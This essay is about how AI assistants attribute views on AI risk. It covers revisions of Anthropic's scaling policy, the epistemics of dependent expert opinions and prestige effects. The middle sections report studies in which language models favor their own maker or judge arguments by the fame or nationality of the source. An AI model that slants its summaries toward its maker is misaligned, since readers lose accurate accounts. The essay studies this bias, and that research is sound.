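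Employees also switch between speaking for a group and speaking for themselves within a few words. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted several posts from September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed that "we" believe AI could kill all humans. He then said that he personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%, that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and that "we" did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

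The 10% figure is Hubinger's alone. His first "we" might mean Anthropic's staff or AI developers in general, and the claim he makes with it is weak, because people who put the risk at 1% and at 60% can both say that AI *could* kill everyone. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks is well placed to notice this, but it is his impression, and an assistant should attribute it to him. Axios also reported that critics consider such warnings hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favors them.

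A journalist's quotation can also leave it unclear who holds a view. Mills reported that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" on X while quoting an essay by Amodei. A reader could take the sentence as the alignment lead's own comment or as a line from the essay. An assistant that shortens this to "Anthropic says development is too fast to keep safe" adds the company as a third possible holder of the view.

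### Nine versions of one policy

Official documents avoid some of these problems because they record what an organization has formally adopted, but they change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through nine versions in under three years. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In Gilbert's terms, this process looks a lot like joint acceptance, at least by the board.

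| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible safeguards and new capability thresholds |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Clearer and additional thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower definition of the insiders that one security standard must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; says explicitly that Anthropic may pause when not required to |
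| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised research threshold and new rules for risk reports |

The most important revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the February 2026 rewrite. Version 2.2 (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.4 (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

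"Anthropic has promised not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards" is therefore outdated. "Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause" is also wrong, because conditional commitments remain. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall level of protection. An assistant that omits these conditions makes the same mistake as one that drops the "unless" from Halvorsen's prediction.

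People disagree about how to interpret version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) presented it as keeping what had worked and improving the rest. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points to a further justification for the change, which is that the old policy made it burdensome to declare that a model had reached a threshold and so gave Anthropic a reason not to.

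Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. One LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying in conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. An assistant can't check those conversations as it can the policy, but if the commenter is right, the employees attributed a firmer position to Anthropic than the policy did.

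Small revisions can also change the meaning of an attribution. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The wording in version 3.0 could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, which multiplies computing power by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Version 3.4 explained that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

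In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. That doubling alone isn't enough to meet the threshold, because the policy also requires that automation could plausibly account for much of it and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic. If an assistant combined METR's estimate with the policy's text and reported that Anthropic considers the threshold crossed, it would be drawing a conclusion for the company, much like the one about the three directors and the pause. It could instead give METR's estimate and any conclusion Anthropic has published.

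Those conclusions are themselves qualified. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The summary "Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is below the threshold" is accurate but omits most of that uncertainty.

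Public records of old versions make this much easier to check. After its update of April 29, Anthropic's list of versions ended at 3.2, so an assistant working from a copy saved then would be two versions behind by July. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists former safety goals with their dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as its public bounty program. It completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the current list on October 19. Without that archive, someone who noticed the goal was gone might report that Anthropic had given up on it.

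### Assistants that describe their own makers

People often ask Claude about Anthropic, ChatGPT about OpenAI and Gemini about Google. In each case, the company that controls the assistant's training has a financial interest in the answer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) notes that a model may reflect its maker's views by accident or by design. Tests so far have found some favoritism, but not in every model.

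*Corporate Loyalty* examines how models respond to news stories about controversies at AI companies. It scores each company's models from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean the models were entirely favorable to their own maker and entirely unfavorable to others, and −1 would mean the reverse. The models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0.15, which the paper describes as 15% partial.

The favoritism can also appear in questions that have little to do with the company. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a social media post and had them estimate the probability that large language models would lead to AGI by 2035. Some versions of the post tagged an AI company, which should have made no difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the tag was OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the tag was Google. The only other models compared were three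 from Anthropic, so the self-favoring bias the paper describes would have to come from them.

Part of the cause may be what a model is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, then measured their preferences between AI companies. The models preferred the company that matched the identity they had been given, by a large margin that was always more than one standard deviation. When told they were a fictional model called Kingo, they strongly preferred its fictional maker, Ramp AI, which they could not have learned from press coverage. Developers commonly use hidden instructions to tell their assistants their name and maker, so the finding could apply to ordinary use. But a preference between company names does not show that a model would distort a summary of a policy.

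None of these experiments measured misattribution. A direct test could use a statement that, like Halvorsen's, criticizes one company's safety policy and attaches a condition. Researchers would prepare copies that differed only in the company's name, ask assistants from several companies to summarize them, and count how often each assistant dropped the condition or softened the criticism. They could also vary the identity given to the assistant. An assistant would be biased if it softened criticism of its maker or exaggerated that criticism to seem fair.

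Such a test would miss a subtler bias in the choice of evidence. Suppose an assistant quotes official policy when describing its own maker but anonymous employees when describing a rival. Every attribution could be accurate, and the comparison would still be unfair, because official policies usually sound more reassuring than worried employees. The reverse choice would be just as unfair to the maker. If the assistant has both kinds of evidence for both companies, it can compare policy with policy and staff with staff. If some of that evidence is missing, it can say so.

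An assistant also has no special knowledge of its maker's opinions, and Claude has to look up Anthropic's latest policy like anyone else. Claude's agreement with Anthropic is not independent support either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well find real errors in such a document, but a reader who saw only that "Claude reviewed the assessment" might mistake the review for an outside opinion. Anthropic's policy provides for outside opinions through external reviewers, who see versions of the risk reports with very few redactions and may publish their disagreements.

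## Using names to judge whether opinions are independent

An assistant that leaves out names might write that ten researchers expect today's alignment methods to fail on much more capable systems. Readers can't tell how much that number matters without knowing how the ten reached their view. If they studied the question separately, one person's mistake would usually not affect the others, but if one of them studied it and the other nine took her word for it, all ten opinions depend on her work. Probably the best reason to include names is that they give readers a way to find out which of these happened.

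### When another believer adds nothing

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree when the novice can't judge their arguments. Counting how many other experts support each side can mislead, as Goldman shows with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows his opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumor from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four simply accepted it from someone else.

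Goldman showed this with Bayes' theorem, which measures the evidence for a claim H by how much more probable that evidence is if H is true than if H is false. When X believes H, the ratio is

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

When Y believes H as well, the ratio for both beliefs together is the one above multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

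If Y follows X blindly, both of these last probabilities are 1, so they cancel and the evidence is no stronger than before. They also cancel if Y goes along with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement strengthens the evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right.

If a reader is undecided about a yes-or-no question and Halvorsen gets such questions right 80% of the time, her opinion alone brings the reader's confidence in her answer to 80%. The table shows how that confidence changes when Renn agrees with her.

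| How Renn forms his opinion | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies her half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Checks her reasoning | 90% | 45% | 89% |
| Works separately and is just as reliable | 80% | 20% | 94% |

Renn's agreement can therefore add evidence even if he got all his information from Halvorsen, as long as he considers objections she missed and would have changed his mind if one had succeeded.

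Goldman concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and depend less on one another. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks creationists rely more heavily on their opinion leaders. He expected scientists in general to be at least partly independent, since they criticize one another's work. But when the philosopher John Pollock suggested that novices could assume independence unless they had evidence against it, Goldman replied that two people in the same field very often owe their views to the same third person. Such shared influence is hard to avoid in a field of one or two thousand people.

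### Followers who choose well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejected Goldman's principle and gave a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the argument with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on her when she predicts a cold day, their trust is evidence that she is reliable, because they may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather.

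Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013. She distinguished people who merely repeat a source from people who assess its reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it. She thought the second group adds evidence even if they adopt the source's view entirely. She agreed that the first group adds none, but explained this by their irrationality rather than by a general rule about dependence.

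An example shows how much evidence such a follower can add. Suppose Halvorsen is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing and right half the time. The reader then expects her to be right 70% of the time. Renn knows nothing about the question but is a good judge of people. He would adopt her view 80% of the time if she were an expert and 20% of the time if she were guessing. If he adopts it, the chance that she is an expert rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that she is right rises from 70% to 82%.

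A second follower who judged her separately and equally well would raise the figure to about 88%. Adding more followers could never raise it above 90%, because they can only show that Halvorsen is an expert, and experts are wrong 10% of the time. If three people who were each right 70% of the time worked on the question separately and agreed, the figure would be 93%.

In this example, Renn passes Goldman's test. From the reader's point of view, he agrees with Halvorsen about 59% of the time when she is right and 30% when she is wrong, because she is more likely to be an expert if she is right. So Goldman and his critics differ less in practice than they seem to. They all give a reader reason to ask whether a follower had any basis for choosing whom to follow.

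In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett defends the usual view against Lackey. He points out that in a case like this, the useful information is Renn's favorable judgment of Halvorsen. A reader who already knew about that judgment would learn nothing more from hearing that Renn then adopted her answer. Barnett proposes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty.

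His definition covers people who have never met. In one of his examples, millions of people tell male chicks from female ones by how the birds strut, and one person does it by how the birds move their heads. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say a bird is male and the one person says it is female, the bird is equally likely to be either, because the millions always give the same answer.

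Alignment has looser versions of this. Researchers at rival companies who have never spoken may all base their forecasts on the same METR report, and any flaw in the report would then affect all of their forecasts.

### The effective number of opinions

Most opinions fall somewhere between copied and fully independent, so it helps to measure how dependent they are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest version, n people estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI research will become fully automated. Their estimates are right on average, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ.

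The variance of the average of their estimates has a contribution from each of the n people and from each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

For m independent people, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it stays below 2 however many opinions are added. This is because each person's error can be split into a part that everyone shares and a part of their own, and averaging tends to cancel only the separate parts.

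| Correlation | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study of 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60, which would make the 13 about as informative as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling.

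These figures may exaggerate the problem if they compare forecasts rather than errors. As Barnett notes, two reliable people will often agree because both are right. The formula requires the correlation between their errors, which is harder to measure on an unsettled question.

### Ten researchers in three groups

Suppose that of the ten researchers in the assistant's answer, five work at the same company, three had the same mentor, and two run a small institute together. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each of these groups and none between groups. The formula gives an effective number for each group. Because the groups are independent, these numbers add up under the best weighting, giving 1.19 + 1.15 + 1.11, or about 3.5.

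| Group | Effective number | Best weight per person |
|---|---|---|
| Five at one company | 1.19 | 6.9% |
| Three with one mentor | 1.15 | 11.1% |
| Two at one institute | 1.11 | 16.1% |

Averaging all ten equally would be worth only about 3.1, because the company's shared error would count too much. A reader doesn't need to calculate these weights, since treating each group as one opinion gives almost exactly the best result.

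Suppose the five at the company think the methods will fail and the other five think they will work. The count is tied, but the first side is worth about 1.2 independent opinions and the second about 2.3. A reader told only that the field is split five to five cannot know this. "Ten researchers agree" is no more informative, because with the correlations in this example it could represent anything from 1.2 independent opinions to 10.

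Names let a reader look up employers, co-authors and acknowledgments. Hubinger's post, for example, thanks Leike for comments, so a reader who finds similar passages in both men's writing has a reason not to treat them as independent. Names and dates also show who spoke first. If two respected colleagues have already publicly endorsed a claim, Renn may reasonably go along with them even though his own evidence points weakly against it. Later researchers then see three people agreeing and may do the same, without learning what Renn's evidence was. Economists call this an information cascade. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reports experiments in which people recognized cascades by considering the order in which others spoke and their social status.

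Names can also help readers look for someone outside the groups they have already heard from. In the example, a sixth person from the company would raise the effective number by about 0.01, while an equally reliable person with no links to the others would raise it by 1. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who found that an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be more useful than a more accurate expert who doesn't.

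Readers can also look up a named person's interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows that someone works for an AI company can consider which answers would benefit that company. It isn't always obvious which answers those are, since some critics regard even the companies' warnings as marketing.

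### Links that names do not show

Names help only readers who know how the people named are connected, or who find out. Someone new to the field will learn little about independence from ten unfamiliar names. Even an insider may not know about a private conversation or an unpublished memo that several people read.

Small hidden links can matter a lot. If all ten researchers in the example also depended on one funder, and this gave people in different groups a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent opinions would fall from 3.5 to about 2.0. A shared funder is plausible in AI safety because much of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving. A reader who used the names to find the three groups but missed the funding would still overestimate the evidence, though by less than someone who treated all ten opinions as independent.

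It is also a mistake to assume that linked people got their opinions from each other. Two colleagues may have joined the same employer because they already shared a view, or they may disagree about nearly everything. A link is only a reason to ask how someone formed an opinion. The claim that Renn holds a view because Halvorsen does is about Renn's reasoning and needs its own evidence.

Readers may also fail to use the links they can see. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same set, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

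People who had seen four different experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would keep improving. People who had seen one expert four times were 13 points more confident than the third group, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Most readers had noticed the repetition. The pattern was the same even among readers who identified every source correctly.

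Yousif and colleagues recognized that this might be reasonable, because readers could assume that journalists check their sources and that an expert cited by four of them must be good. This is much like Coady's argument. So they repeated the experiment with student essays about a tax policy in Sweden, because students would lack the expertise to check sources. Four different sources raised confidence by 12 points and one repeated source by 11. In another version, people had to identify the sources before giving their opinion, and the two effects were still about the same.

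Later work is more encouraging. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten social media posts in favor of genetically modified crops. After four posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited the same expert or different ones. With more posts, confidence leveled off if the expert was always the same but kept rising if the experts differed. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar result.

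People also vary in how they treat independent agreement. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* tested 78 American adults on 60 claims. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% of the adults consistently preferred independent agreement. They also describe an earlier study in which people gave more weight to independent sources only when the researchers strongly emphasized their independence.

The participants in these experiments had never heard of the experts, and most had no firm opinion on the topics. Alignment researchers reading about their own colleagues might do better. Other readers, though, probably won't be able to tell from a list of ten names how independent the opinions are, so an assistant that knows five of the ten work together should say so.

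### Agreement between rivals

Counting links can also understate the value of agreement. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, separates two kinds of independence: deciding autonomously, without accepting a claim just because a colleague does, and approaching a problem from different perspectives. Ten identical experts who decide autonomously are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times, whereas a claim accepted by experts with different knowledge has survived a wider range of possible objections.

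Wright also shows that lower correlation does not by itself make a group more reliable. Members of a closely connected group agree more often, but this may be because they talk one another out of mistakes. Suppose two researchers start with independent errors of variance 1, so their average has a variance of 0.5. Discussing the question then halves the variance of each person's error but gives their errors a correlation of 0.6. The effective number of opinions drops from 2 to 1.25, yet the variance of their average also falls, to 0.4. The effective number measures overlap, so a reader also needs some idea of how good each opinion is.

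Goldman's ratio shows why a rival's agreement can be stronger evidence than another colleague's support. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that Halvorsen is right. If a close colleague would back her 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, the colleague's support would raise that confidence to only about 83%. A critic who rarely concedes anything might agree 40% of the time when Halvorsen is right and 5% of the time when she is wrong, so the critic's agreement would raise it from 80% to 97%.

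In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover enormously important while rejecting their main argument. A reader who knows the warning is his should probably take it more seriously than the same words from one of the book's supporters. An anonymous count would include him as just one more person worried about takeover.

Rivals can still share a mistake, especially if they learned the subject from the same few texts. They can also agree on words they understand differently. Bensinger and Shlegeris, for example, read even "enormously important" very differently. Agreement between rivals is the strongest evidence when the claim is specific enough that one of them could easily have rejected it.

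### Stating the links in place of names

An assistant could describe the links without the names: "Ten researchers have said this. Five work at one company, three had the same mentor, and two run an institute together." From this, the reader can identify the three groups and estimate roughly 3.5 independent opinions, given the correlations in the example. This may even work better than ten bare names, because readers don't have to notice the links themselves. It also keeps any one person's fame from influencing them.

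The main drawback of leaving out names is that readers can't check the description. They have to trust that the assistant found the important links and described them correctly, and its information about mentors and funding may be no better than its information about opinions. The commenter who questioned the makeup of CaML's panel could do so only because CaML had published the names.

Without names, readers also can't reliably combine answers. If one answer mentions five researchers at a company and another, a week later, mentions four, the four may all be among the five, but someone who reads both could easily count nine. Nor can readers look up whether a researcher's past forecasts were accurate, or whether the researcher examined an argument before accepting it.

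Leaving out names does not guarantee privacy. In a field with so many tiny groups, most insiders may know who "two people who run an institute together" are, while newcomers learn nothing from the description.

When an assistant has reliable sources for who holds an opinion, naming those people and saying how they are connected is most informative, and it can be brief: "Halvorsen and two colleagues at her laboratory expect this, as does Renn, who usually disagrees with them." If it can't verify the individual attributions but knows how the group is connected, describing those connections is much better than giving only a count. If it knows only that ten people signed a statement, it can say that it doesn't know how independent they are.

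### When readers consult the same assistants

AI assistants may make people's opinions less independent. Broomell and Budescu quote Robert Winkler's 1981 observation that experts "may use similar aids", meaning tools such as statistical procedures. An AI assistant is an aid that much of a field can consult about almost any question. If it gives many readers the same incomplete account, they may later agree because of that account, just as Barnett's chick sorters agree because of their method.

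To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 30% of the variance in readers' errors comes from what one assistant told all of them. Any two readers' errors then have a correlation of 0.3, and even a million readers would be worth only about 3.3 independent opinions. If three assistants each served a third of the readers and made unrelated errors, the readers would be worth about 10. Models trained on much of the same text probably share many of their errors, so having several assistants would help less than this.

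This is an argument, and the 30% figure is invented. The effect could also go the other way for some people. Someone who got all their opinions about alignment from one podcast might hear more views from an assistant and then depend less on the podcast's host. To measure the effect, researchers could ask people to make forecasts about AI after consulting the same assistant, different assistants or the original documents. Once the outcomes were known, they could compare how strongly errors were correlated within each group.

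If the argument is right, assistants have another reason to name people and link to what they wrote. Readers who follow the links can notice what a summary left out, and different readers will notice different things. If an assistant only gives a count, such as ten researchers, readers have no links to follow, so everyone who relies on the count repeats the same judgment about whom to include.

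## How a famous name changes the reader's judgement

Names help readers work out whether opinions are independent, but they also change how convincing an argument seems. A prestige effect occurs when the standing of the person credited with a claim changes how someone judges it. Researchers measure it by showing people the same text under different names.

### One manuscript under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether a famous name changes reviewers' judgement, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the comparison did not depend on their employer. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received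 534 reports. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

Some invitations named an author. Among the researchers who replied to these, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith and 28.5% when it named Inoua. People who are keen to review a laureate's paper may also judge it more leniently, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author.

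| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers could defend some of this difference, since a laureate may be less likely to have made a mistake they cannot see. But Smith's name also raised their ratings on all six questions about the paper's quality, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate, which they could check by looking at them.

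The experiment used one paper, one journal and one pair of authors, and readers may have inferred more than fame from their names. But other evidence is consistent with its result. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, describe an earlier randomized trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for people at top-ranked institutions. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, although conferences choose their own rules and may differ in other ways.

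### Titles, parties and citations

Ordinary readers respond to much weaker signals than a Nobel Prize. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a professional title beside the name changed how credible people found medical posts on X. Which of two titles they saw made no significant difference.

The same name can also affect two readers in opposite ways. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which Hanel and colleagues tested how Democrats and Republicans responded to sayings with no obvious political slant. Both groups agreed with the sayings more when the researchers credited them to a politician from their own party, and less when they credited them to a rival. If alignment has camps of this kind, naming a prominent pessimist could make an argument more convincing to some readers and less to others.

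Less is known about names inside AI-generated answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations and found that citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because suspicious people are more likely to check. But *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that another kind of label, a model's perceived national origin, did not affect how persuasive the model was.

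No published experiment seems to vary which researcher an AI answer names. It would be fairly easy to have readers rate versions of an answer about an alignment dispute that credit its main argument to a famous researcher, to an unknown one or to nobody. If the two researchers had made the argument together, as Smith and Inoua had, crediting either one would not misattribute it.

### Models that judge arguments

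AI models show prestige effects too. In the closest parallel to the laureate experiment, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, 2025) gave four models 330 economics papers under the names of leading economists, under invented names or with no name. On a six-point scale from rejection to acceptance, GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher under the names of top male economists than with no name. Two other models also favored famous authors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four gave higher ratings to papers credited to someone at MIT or Harvard.

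Invented names made no difference compared with no name, so these models did not penalize unknown authors as Inoua's reviewers did. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, showing GPT-4o mini any author lowered its rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. Papers credited to less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field.

A name can influence a model even without an argument. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added a line to exam questions saying that someone thought a particular answer was correct. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right on its own, 52% when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and 19% when a board-certified physician did. Authority can also have the opposite effect. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more authoritative sources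 moved four models slightly towards clearly false claims, but further away from claims stated in absolute terms.

Models' judgements also depend on whether a claim fits the person credited with it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the source. With no source, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the source was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view.

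Those models are old, and the sources were nationalities, not well-known people. But Loi reports a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-6 Sol. It rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same for both groups, so a general preference for one group cannot explain the gap.

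In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (November 2026), Yeste, Greco and colleagues tested how naming a politician changes support for a post. They took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. The model gpt-oss-20b then played 791 invented people with different values and judged the same posts with no author and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19.

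These averages combine personas that reacted differently. Left-wing personas marked posts down by 0.05 under Sánchez's name and 0.29 under Abascal's. Right-wing personas marked them down least under Feijóo's name (0.05) and most under Sánchez's (0.13). Around two thirds of the individual answers did not change. The personas are not voters, and a single model played all of them, but the experiment shows that a well-known name can make a text less convincing than no name.

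Models may still be less susceptible than people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels marking a comment as written by a human or an AI biased people's judgments about fallacies more than models'.

### Naming the holder and rating the argument

An assistant that explains a dispute often says both who holds each view and how good their arguments are. Suppose Halvorsen is famous, Renn is not, and their arguments are equally good. If the assistant writes that Halvorsen "makes a strong case" while Renn "speculates", readers will assume it is describing the arguments, when it may be reacting to the names.

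Readers then react to the names, so Halvorsen's reputation counts twice. If her reputation justifies doubling the odds that she is right, a reader who starts at 50% should end up at 67%. But if the assistant has already used the word "strong" to reflect her reputation and the reader doubles the odds again, the reader ends up at 80%.

The reputation may also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues' right-wing personas preferred the three leaders in the same order as right-wing Spaniards did in every monthly survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys since then. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. An assistant could likewise judge a researcher by the reputation they had when its training data ended.

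Loi argues that models mix up three questions: whether the source would plausibly say this, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. An assistant should answer each separately. If a claim seems out of character for Halvorsen, that is a reason to check whether Halvorsen made it, but it doesn't make the argument any weaker.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark about bias in news articles, allows quoting an expert as long as the credential doesn't replace the evidence. For example, "Halvorsen, a world-renowned expert, warns that the methods will fail" breaks this rule, while "Halvorsen, who tested the methods on four models, found that they failed on two" follows it.

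### Whether the author matters once the argument is clear

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a LessWrong post from December 2007, Yudkowsky argued that an author's standing adds little once someone fully understands the argument. He imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener has good reason to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

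His reasoning is that the truth of a claim affects which arguments exist for it, and those arguments affect what experts believe. An expert's opinion is therefore indirect evidence about the arguments. Someone who has the arguments already doesn't need it:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

The usual reply is that readers can seldom check the whole argument. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones have good arguments. Halvorsen endorses 90% of claims with good arguments and 30% of the rest. A reader examines the argument for one claim, judges it good, and then learns that Halvorsen endorses the claim.

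| How often the reader judges arguments correctly | Confidence before hearing from Halvorsen | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has not examined the argument | 50% | 65% |
| 75% of the time | 65% | 74% |
| 90% of the time | 74% | 78% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

Halvorsen's endorsement is worth 15 points to a reader who has not examined the argument and nothing to one who judges it perfectly. Most readers of an assistant's answer are in between, especially since they see only a summary of the argument. Her opinion would help even the perfect judge if she had seen evidence that the argument leaves out, such as unpublished results. Yudkowsky accepted much of this in the same post, writing that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions built up over decades.

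For some alignment questions, readers have nearly everything they need to judge the answer themselves, such as whether a proof about hallucination rates is valid, whether a conclusion follows from its stated premises, or whether an experiment with public code and an open model gives the reported result. A reader who can follow the argument has little need to know who made it.

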